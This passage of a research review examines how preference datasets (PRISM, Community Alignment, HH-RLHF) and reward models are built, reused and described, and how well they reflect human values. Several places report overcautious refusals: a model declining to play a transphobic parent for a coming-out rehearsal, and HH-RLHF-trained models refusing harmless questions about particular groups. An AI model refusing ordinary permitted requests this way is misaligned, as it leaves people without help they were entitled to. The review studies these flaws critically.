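Truthfulness was by far the most common request, at 49%. No other value exceeded 23%. Most of those who asked for it simply wanted answers to be "factual" or "accurate", but those who said more had different things in mind:

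- Some wanted the model to present all sides and let users decide.
- Some wanted reliable sources or the consensus of experts.
- A smaller group pointed to methods such as peer review and fact-checking.
- Others wanted unpopular claims stated openly, without "political correctness".

An answer that gives only the expert consensus on a disputed question would satisfy someone who wants reliable sources and annoy someone who wants to hear every side. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture these differences. However, they don't report how many people held each view. Most never elaborated, so the 49% could agree more than the examples suggest.

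The disagreements about human-like behavior and guardrails (limits on what a model will say or help with) are easier to count.

| Subject | Respondents who raised it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behavior | 229 (15%) | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails | 162 (11%) | 65% | 11% | 23% |
| Influencing users, or being biased | 282 (19%) | 4% | 2% | 94% |

Some respondents wanted warmth even if it was fake. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way". Others wanted the model to stay impersonal, and a few found human-like behavior "very creepy". Supporters of guardrails worried about harm to users and others, while opponents complained of censorship. One respondent had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the model refused to play the parent.

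These percentages apply only to people who brought the subject up. About 85% of respondents didn't mention human-like behavior, and nobody knows how they would have answered a direct question. The answers averaged about 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind" preferences.

They also argue that comparisons between two answers can't capture conditional requests, such as a wish that the model never sound human "unless otherwise asked". This seems too strong, because a reward model also receives the prompt and could learn such a rule from enough examples of prompts that do and don't ask the model to sound human.

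### Community Alignment

A representative sample is of limited use if people can't find the answer they want among the options. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, asking people to compare them won't reveal this difference in preference.

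To find out how common this is, the researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants chose among four replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected three of the replies to differ along one of several dimensions, and the main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression.

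People varied a great deal within every country, while nearly all of the 21 language models' answers in English leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Of the participants, 59% leaned further towards tradition, security or both than any of the models did.

Some of the human variation is probably noise. Each person saw only 20 requests, about 14 of them on these two dimensions, and the main analysis excluded cases where the person chose the fourth reply, an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model. Scores based on so few choices would vary even if everyone held the same views. But noise wouldn't explain why people's scores centred on "balanced" while the models' scores all fell to one side.

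Developers usually generate candidate replies independently, so the replies tend to resemble one another. Zhang and colleagues propose instead asking a single model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values". With this method, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose on average from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

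They then tested whether this helps training, using PRISM's opening messages. GPT-4o simulated people with a particular set of values and picked the reply that fit them best. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original replies barely moved towards the chosen values, while those fine-tuned on the more varied replies beat their starting versions roughly 70 to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the outcome, so the experiment doesn't show that real people would notice the improvement. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer multi-country dataset, cites this work as showing that PRISM lacks "value diversity", but the experiment examined the replies in PRISM, not the values of its participants.

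The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, is much larger than PRISM but covers fewer countries. To produce it, Meta hired 3,603 people through a data-labelling platform rather than using the 15,000 survey respondents.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries | 38 (by residence) | 5 |
| Sets of replies judged | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Median number judged per person | 19 | 67 |
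| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Subset balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people, 2 countries | 2,215 people, 5 countries |
| Hourly pay | £9 | $28 to $90 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 requests, so the data show how opinion divides on a single request. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their balanced subsets "representative" because they matched the subsets on fewer characteristics than the YouGov survey.

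### What broader recruitment supports

Both datasets strengthen the inference from annotators to people at large, though even good samples from five countries do not represent all of humanity. With PRISM, a researcher can make a claim about British adults and report the age, ethnicity and gender of the annotators whose judgments support it. The records also show where groups disagree, but a developer who trains an ordinary reward model on either dataset will pool the groups' choices again.

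Both datasets consist of conversations, so their ratings are weak evidence about how people would want a model to do other work, such as managing their email or writing software. PRISM also told the models to keep answers to 50 words, though many ran over. Even within chat, which models people preferred depended partly on the subject. In PRISM, Zephyr-7B ranked high when people raised controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, and the reverse was true of Claude 2.

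The choices recorded in these datasets also may not reflect people's values. PRISM's participants stated their priorities in the survey and later rated their reasons for choosing a model, but the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task itself may partly explain this, and they can't rule out that some people picked a "bad" model because it was more fun to talk to. When Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations, they found two in which the user chose the answer with the most factual errors. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they are similar to the cases in HH-RLHF where workers preferred replies with broken links. Other researchers have since used PRISM to test more directly whether people's judgments are consistent.

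In Community Alignment, a person's choice of reply may be better evidence of what they want from a chatbot than of how they live. A religious person might well prefer a neutral reply from a chatbot. PRISM's survey found no consensus that models should reflect their users' values.

Payment and language also limit both datasets. The participants do paid tasks online, and their reasons for taking part may differ from those of ordinary users. PRISM is almost entirely in English, which affects the model responses on offer as well as who chooses between them. When Zhang and colleagues tested models in Hindi, some shifted towards the traditional and survival-oriented answers that they rarely gave in English.

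## How later papers reuse these datasets and describe them

PRISM and Community Alignment link each judgment to a particular participant, but many researchers who need preference data reuse an older dataset. They then have to describe, often in a sentence or two, choices that someone else collected for another purpose.

### The paper that introduced DPO

Rafailov and colleagues wanted to show that DPO, a much simpler method, could replace reinforcement learning. They took their training comparisons from three sources.

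| Task | Who or what chose | Standard | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing film reviews | A sentiment classifier, which rates how positive a text is | Positive tone | The same classifier |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | TL;DR annotators | OpenAI researchers' idea of a good summary | GPT-4, checked against 25 people |
| Answering a single message | HH-RLHF workers | More helpful, or more harmful with the label reversed | GPT-4 |

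In the first task, a model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier, rather than people, picked the winner of all six pairings. This was sensible for a controlled test because the researchers knew the true standard and could measure how well each method met it.

In the abstract, Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO can train models "to align with human preferences as well as or better than existing methods". In the closing discussion, they write that it trains a model "to satisfy human preferences". Neither passage mentions human values or identifies the humans. They go further in the introduction, where they describe the preference sets used by existing methods as representing behaviors "that humans find safe and helpful".

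"Human preferences" refers to different kinds of judgment in these datasets. The TL;DR annotators applied the researchers' standard, and the red-teaming workers in HH-RLHF picked the worse reply. Rafailov and colleagues say the label in HH-RLHF marks "the human-preferred response", which is accurate only for the helpfulness part.

For summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with the Reddit user's own summary. It chose DPO's summary over the user's about 61% of the time, and that of PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, 57% of the time. For chat, GPT-4 compared the model's reply with the one marked as preferred in HH-RLHF. It was prompted to judge only which was "more helpful", although about a quarter of the dataset is about harm.

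GPT-4 did not always keep to that question. In one test, a user asks for the home address of an heir to a hotel fortune. The DPO model refuses, while the dataset's preferred reply gives no address but mentions the family's ranch in Colorado. GPT-4 chose the refusal, explaining that it "emphasizes the importance of privacy and laws". Many people would agree with that choice, but the instructions had not given GPT-4 that standard.

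In another test, a user asks what 7 plus 2 is. The dataset's preferred reply is "11". The DPO model answers nine, then rambles about an "arithmetic-prefix method" that it seems to have invented. GPT-4 picked "11" as "direct and accurate". Rafailov and colleagues point out the mistake, but their tables label the dataset's preferred replies "GT", for ground truth, a term for answers known to be correct. A worker had only marked "11" as better, or less harmful, than one alternative.

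Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with people's for the summaries but not for the chat replies. Their 25 volunteers were students, recent graduates and visitors at Stanford, mostly in computer science. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked which summary better covered the important points, and 54% when the question also asked for concision. The researchers used the second wording for their main results because it came closer to the volunteers' choices overall. On the pairs comparing DPO with PPO, the volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time and with GPT-4, using that wording, 67% of the time.

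These problems do little to weaken the paper's central claim, which is about methods. DPO and PPO learned from the same TL;DR comparisons and the same judge evaluated both, so whose standard the labels expressed hardly matters when comparing them. The claim about satisfying human preferences has weaker support. For summaries it rests on the judgments of a small group of volunteers, and for chat on GPT-4's. When the models summarized news articles instead of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summary to the reference summary at most 36% of the time. DPO still beat PPO, which reached 26%, but these results are weak evidence that either had learned what people want from summaries in general.

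Later descriptions of DPO leave out the datasets. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats that the method trains a model "to satisfy human preferences". The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as optimizing a model "based on user preferences". Both explain an algorithm, and a developer could run DPO on users' choices. But "user" suggests someone who wanted the answer, and the TL;DR annotators were contractors judging summaries of strangers' posts.

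### A reversed label

*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) loses a smaller detail. The paper tests a cheaper training method, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. One of its six datasets is the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. An appendix describes this data as the work of crowdworkers "choosing the more harmless of a pair", but Bai and colleagues had asked them to choose the more harmful one.

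The mistake was probably careless phrasing. Three researchers worked on both this paper and Google's comparison of AI and human feedback. For that comparison, the researchers told their AI judge to pick the more harmful reply, as Anthropic's workers had done.

For the arithmetic of training, the difference hardly matters. Suppose that workers pick the more harmful of two replies with a probability that depends on the difference between two harm scores, *h*₁ and *h*₂. If the reward is defined as minus the harm, so that *r* = −*h*, then

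$$P(y_1 \text{ picked as more harmful}) = \sigma(h_1 - h_2) = \sigma(r_2 - r_1)$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry probability that the second reply beats the first, given their rewards. Engineers can therefore swap the "chosen" and "rejected" labels and train as usual. Anthropic researchers did this in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), and the resulting model gives lower scores to more harmful replies.

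The swap preserves the ranking only if workers would have made the opposite choice when asked the opposite question. That seems likely when one reply contains a slur and the other is a polite refusal. It is less certain when both replies are mild, or when a worker who is trying to provoke the model picks the reply that is most useful for the next attempt.

Reversing the labels also can't change which conversations took place. Red-team conversations continued from the more harmful reply. If workers had chosen the more harmless one, the dataset would contain many conversations that continue after a refusal.

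A reader of the appendix would also think that people had endorsed one reply as safer in 42,000 cases, but the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues found that the "preferred" replies were often harmful or confused.

None of this affects Sidahmed and colleagues' main result, which is that training a small set of parameters performed about as well as training the full model on the same labels. After reinforcement learning, a larger Google model rated 98.2% of replies harmless with the first method and 96.6% with the second. Because a model produced these ratings and the researchers checked them against human feedback on only 50 samples, they would be weak evidence about what people find harmless even if the appendix were right.

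### A hundred papers that cite HH-RLHF

To learn how researchers usually treat the dataset, Chehbouni and colleagues followed their audit with a survey of papers that cite the HH-RLHF paper. By their count, the paper had more than 1,000 citations, and developers had used the data to train over 200 models. They read the 100 citing papers that Google Scholar ranked most relevant, a ranking that takes account of citations, venue and date. For each, they noted its field, its reason for citing the work and whether it mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

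Fewer than half of these papers were about safety. Most used the dataset as a benchmark for methods that optimize for human preferences, or cited the work as background on learning from human feedback. Chehbouni and colleagues call this "quite intriguing", since Anthropic had built the dataset to make models safer. It is less surprising given that researchers testing an algorithm need a large public set of comparisons that others have also used. The content of the comparisons is almost irrelevant for that purpose, and "aligned with human preferences" may mean little more than a higher score on the benchmark.

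Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, or an "alignment tax", and treated it as a necessary consequence of making models safe. Chehbouni and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues had presented the trade-off as a limitation of their own data. Some conflict is unavoidable, since a harmless model has to refuse requests such as how to kill someone. But refusing innocent questions about a particular group, as the models in the audit often did, makes nobody safer. Describing those refusals as a necessary consequence of safety mistakes a fault in one dataset for a general property of safety.

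The survey is brief, and its figures are best taken as rough. Chehbouni and colleagues give "half" and "fewer than half" rather than exact counts, and they note that the ranking may have left out older or less-cited work. They also searched for "tax" together with "trade-off", although the two words can refer to different things. An alignment tax usually means a loss of general ability, and Bai and colleagues had reported little or no such loss for large models. The survey doesn't separate papers about this loss from papers about the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

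### Ninety-four papers on value alignment

Smart and colleagues studied the language of values directly. They started from four influential papers, including those on InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, and used an academic search service to collect 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. Each of the four has more than 1,000 citations, so some filter must have reduced the number. The researchers mention a criterion based on "value alignment" but don't explain it. They sorted the 576 papers by citation count, discarded those that used the term only in passing, and kept 94.

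They then read these papers with a list of questions drawn from philosophy, sociology and anthropology. After an initial reading, they added the question of whether a paper said what values are. They had left it out of the first draft because they assumed that papers on value alignment would say this.

Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no specific group whose values a model should follow. Only 29 papers reported how many people rated outputs, and the number was usually below 100.

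The researchers sampled well-cited papers that treat values as a central subject, so these percentages don't describe the whole field. Strikingly few of the sampled papers defined the term, but the sample can't show how often ordinary papers on training methods mention human values in the first paragraph and never again.

The answers are also less certain than the percentages make them look. Two of the researchers read each paper, and the report gives both their raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

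| Finding | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| 91% name no specific group | 80.1% | 0.30 |
| 79% do not define or describe values | 75.1% | 0.22 |
| 29 papers give the number of raters | 63.7% | 0.06 |

On the question about definitions, two readers who each said "no" at random 79% of the time would agree on 67% of the papers (0.79² + 0.21²). The actual readers agreed on 75%, which is not much better. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates. Smart and colleagues also report an alternative measure, which gives 0.50, but the readers still disagreed about one paper in four.

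Despite this, the main finding that most of these papers don't define values probably still holds. If 79% is the share of all the readers' answers, and every answer was yes or no, then both readers found no definition in about two thirds of the papers, and at least one reader found one in the other third. The exact figure depends on what a reader accepts as a definition.

The finding on preferences has the best support, but it also required judgment. Smart and colleagues cite Siththaranjan and colleagues' work on how reward models pool people's preferences as basing values on principles, but another reader might well have put it in the other category. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are hard to reduce to two or three answers and that they didn't resolve every disagreement. They put overall agreement at around 85%, but the 15 rates in their table average about 70%.

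Smart and colleagues' figures on raters are inconsistent. They report that 29 papers gave the number of human raters and that 77% of the papers using human raters did not. If those 29 were the remaining 23%, about 126 papers would have used human raters, but the sample contained only 94 papers. The 77% may be a share of the readers' answers rather than of the papers. The count of 29 is easier to interpret, but the two readers agreed on this question only slightly more often than expected by chance.

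Smart and colleagues published their review in August 2026, but their search stopped at 2024. The two 2025 descriptions of DPO and the 2026 papers that link InstructGPT to human values show that broad wording has continued, but not whether it has become more or less common.

### When "values" entered the literature

*The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), an earlier review, gives some idea of how the vocabulary changed. The team searched two large collections of papers for titles containing at least two keywords, such as "human", "value", "preferences" or "feedback", and added relevant papers from the references, for a total of 95. Two team members separately judged whether to include each of the same 70 papers, and agreed 82% of the time. The automated search ended in February 2023, before DPO appeared.

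Of the 95 papers, 72 trained or tried to align models. Of these, 22 used older kinds of language technology. They were published between 2014 and 2019 and covered tasks such as translation and dialogue. They tried to produce text that people would prefer, sometimes in very concrete ways, such as keeping an author's personality in a translation, and none aimed at human values.

The other 50 used large language models, and many had broader aims. Some aimed for text that was less "immoral" or more "pro-social", and mostly assumed that everyone shares the relevant values. Others aimed for "high-quality" output, with little discussion of whether people agree on what that is. Kirk and colleagues found no consistent distinction between "preferences" and "values". "Preferences" could mean usefulness, taste in style or principles of behavior, while "values" could mean acceptable social conduct or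 simply making decisions unlikely to cause harm.

The contrast between the two periods suggests that talk of values spread as models became more general. Developers have more reason to mention human values when they build a chatbot that answers any question than when they build a translation system. But the early group of papers is small, and the search terms affected which papers Kirk and colleagues found.

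They also checked what each paper disclosed about its annotators. Only nine of the 50 had solid documentation, such as a demographic breakdown. Three of the nine are the papers that introduced TL;DR (Stiennon et al.), InstructGPT (Ouyang et al.) and HH-RLHF (Bai et al.). So when later papers describe these datasets vaguely, poor documentation is not the reason.

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares "alignment" to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word that unites people because each group can give it its own meaning. The paper quotes several others that use phrases like "human values" or "what humans want", and argues that such phrases work only while they stay abstract. Once researchers collect data, somebody has to decide which behavior counts and whose interpretation of the words to use.

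Kirk and her co-authors quote Askell and colleagues' phrase about an assistant "aligned with human values" but, slightly unfairly, leave out the rest of the sentence, which defines the phrase as helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). Their review does offer a response, describing these three qualities as unobjectionable only because nobody has defined them precisely. But even a vague definition rules some things out, since nobody would call a bomb recipe harmless.

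Kirk and colleagues propose a set of distinctions that is more useful than the label. Researchers can ask annotators about quality in general (broad) or about named traits (specific), and they can define the terms (prescriptive) or leave annotators to interpret them (descriptive). The TL;DR project asked which summary was best and then defined "good" in detail, so Kirk and colleagues classify it as broad and prescriptive. They classify HH-RLHF as specific and descriptive because it named its traits and left workers to interpret them. This classification fits the red-teaming part better than the helpfulness part, for which workers had a page of instructions.

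The distinction between prescriptive and descriptive data affects what a later paper can claim. Prescriptive data are evidence about a set of guidelines, and disagreement among annotators is a fault to reduce. In descriptive data, which are evidence about the people who answered, that disagreement is part of the finding. Rafailov and colleagues reported results on both kinds of data, TL;DR and HH-RLHF, together as alignment with "human preferences".

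### From vague wording to wrong claims

The surveys differ in what they read and how they chose it.

| Survey | Material | Period | Information about annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 50 papers training large language models | To early 2023 | 9 had solid documentation |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | 100 papers citing HH-RLHF | 2022 to 2024 | Not counted |
| Smart and colleagues | 94 papers on value alignment | 2016 to 2024 | 29 gave a number of raters |
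| Chalkidis | Documents on six model families | 2022 to 2025 | Limited on selection, training and background |

Chalkidis reviewed the companies' own documents as well as research papers. Working alone, he used the same ten questions to assess the documents on each model family, including who chose the objectives and how the company hired its annotators. Most documents described how annotators recorded their judgments but gave much less detail about how the company chose and trained them, or how their backgrounds might have affected the data.

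The rise from nine papers in 50 to 29 in 94 doesn't show that disclosure improved, because Kirk and colleagues required details such as demographics, while Smart and colleagues counted any figure for the number of raters. The four surveys also overlap, so their results are not independent confirmations. The HH-RLHF paper appears in all four, as a reviewed paper, a starting point or the object of study, and the InstructGPT paper appears in three.

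Still, the surveys broadly agree that papers often leave "values" undefined, use "preferences" in its place, and tell readers little about whose preferences these were. None measured how often this leads to a false claim.

Some papers have good reason not to specify which values they mean. Smart and colleagues quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who write that they "do not need to solve hard philosophical questions of human values" before aligning a model that does research. They also quote Leike and colleagues (2018), who call their approach "agnostic to the ethical paradigm" as long as someone supplies enough feedback. Readers may doubt these assumptions, but the papers' claims are conditional on them. A paper that proposes a method for learning from whatever feedback it receives doesn't have to name the group whose values the feedback expresses.

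To count slippage, a reader would have to take each paper's broadest statement about its results, work out which of the four inferences it depends on, and look for evidence for them in the paper or its sources. Different claims in the same paper would often get different results. Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of DPO with PPO would pass this check, but their statement about human preferences would need more support for chat. Sidahmed and colleagues misdescribe their data, but their conclusion doesn't depend on the description.

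Chehbouni and colleagues' figure on the trade-off comes closest to a count of errors, because the claim that making a model safer makes it less helpful is about cause and could be false. Their experiments, which covered only three small models and had mixed results, give some support to the rival explanation that flaws in the data are responsible. They didn't check whether each paper that repeated the claim had its own evidence.

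## What tests of reward models and annotators have found

A broad claim about a reward model may be true even if the paper making it offers no evidence. Other researchers have directly tested parts of such claims by checking whether reward models reproduce their labels or whether the models' scores match the opinions of wider groups of people. Nobody has found a direct test of whether choices reveal values, but there is evidence on the easier question of whether annotators' answers reveal stable preferences.

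### What a reward model adds to its labels

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models that did well on RewardBench, a public benchmark. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary was about 128,000 words and word fragments for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3, and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. One developer had trained a reward model on each of these with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "love", and the Llama-based one to versions of "freedom".

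In the 2026 follow-up, Christian measured this difference with a psychologists' word list that sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "love"). The same ten reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

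The contrast is relative, because the ten top-scoring words for Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words on average (3.7 versus 2.3). The averages for Gemma-based models were 5 and 0.

Model size could have explained some of this difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based model had more than 8 billion. Christian therefore trained new reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a second dataset, offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons, while TL;DR has about 65,000. Even then, reward models built on a third family, Qwen, remained different from the other two.

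The labels were the same, so they can't have caused this difference. Before any reward training, the Llama base models already leaned towards "freedom" and the Gemma base models towards "love" in all 21 pairings that Christian compared. Preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever, and where the labels give little guidance, a reward model seems to keep the tendencies of its base model.

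This weakens even the narrowest claim about a reward model, that it captures these annotators' preferences, but mainly for text unlike anything they judged. Two reward models could predict the annotators' choices equally well and still score "love" and "freedom" differently. It is less clear how much this matters for full-length answers. Christian and colleagues found similar patterns when they searched for high-scoring answers several words long, but many of those answers were ungrammatical strings that no chatbot would produce.

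### Where reward models disagree with their own training labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examines what a reward model learns from HH-RLHF by comparing two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first was trained on three other datasets, including TL;DR, and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo marked every text in the dataset for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. The researchers then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", the number of points it added to a text's score, holding the prompt and the other features constant. Harmlessness lowered the score by 0.85 points in the first model and raised it by 2.09 points in the second, whose scores ran from −8.5 to 6.2. Eloquence added 1.40 points in the first model and 0.81 in the second. So the second model learned to reward roughly what Anthropic wanted the data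 to teach.

The researchers also counted "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which a model gives the higher score to the reply that the human label rejects. It was 43% for the first model and 26% for the second. (The abstract seems to apply the 26% only to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human label, but it describes the whole dataset.)

Noisy labels alone could make a reward model get almost a quarter of its own training data wrong. If HH-RLHF workers agree with each other as often as they did with Anthropic's researchers, 63% of the time, then by the same arithmetic as for the TL;DR annotators, each worker would pick the more popular reply about 75.5% of the time. A reward model that always favoured the more popular reply would contradict a single worker's label about 24.5% of the time. To match the labels much more closely, it would have to memorise individual workers'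 unusual choices.

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments suggest that many of the disputed labels are doubtful. It rated the two replies as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs. Among the rest, its choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched it, but on only 34% of those where neither did. In the second group, it usually agreed with the reward models rather than the worker. Revel and colleagues recognise that GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could share a bias, but they also read pairs themselves and often could not tell the two replies apart.

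The second model was also somewhat sensitive to style. Its agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71% after another language model rewrote 1% of the pairs in a different tone. This drop is small, and the problem is milder than the TL;DR model's excessive preference for length.

The model can still fairly be said to have learned "these annotators' preferences", if that means their typical choices. The study can't support a broader claim, because it measures the model against the annotators' own labels.

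### Comparing reward models with the public

To compare reward models with wider groups, Yang used 493 questions from American opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center. Each of seven open reward models scored every answer option for each question. Yang turned these scores into percentages:

$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 67%, 24% and 9%. Yang then measured how far the resulting percentages were from the answers of 60 demographic groups.

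The models most closely matched people from the American South, people with less formal education and people with incomes below $30,000. They poorly matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. The seven models ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings. They agreed most about income groups (0.91) and hardly at all about whether citizens or non-citizens were the better match (0.05).

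A reward model can come closest to poorer Southerners on this measure without sharing their opinions. A model that gave every option the same score would have no opinions, yet it would come closest to whichever group's answers were most evenly spread. The match also varied more between models than between groups. On questions drawn from PRISM, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

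Yang also tested whether telling a model whom to represent would help. One method added a short description of a person to the prompt, another told the model to answer as a member of a group, and a third inserted an answered survey question about the person's background. The effects were statistically detectable but tiny (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the target groups better without the added text. Reward models rarely learn to use such descriptions from ordinary preference data, so this isn't very surprising. A developer therefore can't make a pooled reward model represent a particular group just by naming the group in the prompt.

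Christian and colleagues also compared the ten reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where volunteers see two items from Wikipedia and choose which they "rank higher". About 12,500 users had made 1.8 million choices among about 7,500 items. The models agreed with the volunteers' ranking only moderately. The average Kendall correlation was 0.29, which means a model and the volunteers put about 65% of item pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The models agreed with one another on about 78% of pairs.

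"Universe" ranked first for the volunteers and 320th on average for the models. "Black people" ranked around 200th for the volunteers and around 6,600th for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect harmlessness training is responsible, because identity terms appear often in the replies annotators reject. This would be the same side effect Chehbouni and colleagues found when models trained on HH-RLHF refused harmless questions about some groups.

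The volunteers are not a representative sample either. They saw pictures and chose what they personally ranked higher, whereas the models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. So the 65% is a poor estimate of how well reward models match humanity. Both comparisons still count against an unqualified claim to capture "human preferences", because reward models that matched people in general shouldn't match some groups consistently better than others, or differ so much among themselves.

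Neither study shows that unrepresentative annotators are the cause. The base model could be responsible, as it was for "love" and "freedom". One of Yang's seven models also came from the UltraFeedback project, where GPT-4 supplied the labels. Yang collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### What annotators decide for themselves

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators to judges, who have to use discretion when legal principles conflict or don't settle a case. In one of their examples, a user has a health complaint, and the two replies are "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor". A principle of being helpful favours the first, and a principle of referring people to experts favours the second. The annotator has to put one principle above the other, but the record of the choice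 doesn't include the reason for it.

To measure how often this happens, they took 21 principles from an earlier project that wrote principles with public input. GPT-4o judged which reply in each pair better followed each principle, or whether there was no clear difference. They did this for the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and for PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In the rest, either all the principles that favoured a reply favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either reply and the annotator had no principle to guide their choice.

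Even when the principles agreed, human annotators went against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh because HH-RLHF's workers never saw the 21 principles, and the consensus is a set of verdicts by GPT-4o. When GPT-4o acted as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because its own verdicts had defined that consensus. Some of the workers' choices were surely careless, but others may reflect a reasonable view that differs from GPT-4o's verdicts.

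Cases where the principles conflict are more informative. Buyl and colleagues used them to rank the principles by how often each one won, much as chess ratings rank players. In HH-RLHF, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, and being helpful and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. The workers were told to pick the more harmful reply, which should produce a ranking that puts avoiding harm first, so the result is not good evidence that they cared little about free speech.

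Reward models that the researchers trained on these labels reproduced the ranking fairly well, ordering 14 to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the human labels. Language models trained against those reward models differed on many more pairs, 44% for one based on Mistral and 71% for one based on Llama. The figures were about as high before this training (39% and 69%), so the training had no clear effect on them. However, the researchers asked the language models to judge pairs of replies and didn't examine the replies they wrote. A small model can judge replies poorly and still write ones that the reward model scores highly.

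Instructions that leave this much open make it hard to say that the labels express any particular set of values. They are less of a problem for the claim that the labels express these annotators' preferences, because annotators can follow their own preferences where the instructions leave them a choice.

### When the same person answers differently

All of this assumes that annotators had preferences to record. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on a similar assumption about voters. When surveys asked the same people the same political questions at different times, many gave nearly random answers. He concluded that these were non-attitudes, given only because someone had asked.

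Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences and measurement artifacts. A constructed preference is a judgment someone forms on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording. For example, people react differently to a 90% survival rate than to the equivalent 10% death rate. A measurement artifact is an answer that comes from the procedure, as when an annotator misreads the task.

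Researchers looked for problems such as inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which Americans rated how harmful requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 44 cases where a person gave the same answer to the same message ratings at least 15 points apart. One participant wrote "Hello", got the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

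The researchers judged 25 of the 44 cases to be non-attitudes, all of them about greetings, thanks and simple facts. They classified three of the four cases about ethics or politics as constructed preferences and the fourth as a real but unsettled view. So the clearest evidence that people lacked a preference comes from text that nobody would use as evidence of human values. The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common inconsistency is. Across PRISM, repeat ratings within a conversation differed by only about 6 points on average.

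Another of their figures is probably misleading. They report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs. The figure seems to come from a pool of about 44,000 pairs matched on the user's message. Pairing the different replies that each participant rated for the same opening message would produce up to about 50,000 pairs. If the pool was built this way, most of the "conflicts" are people rating different replies differently.

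The test of wording in PluriHarms is stronger. Up to 100 people rated both versions of three requests that the researchers considered equivalent.

| Request | Average harm, first wording | Average harm, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
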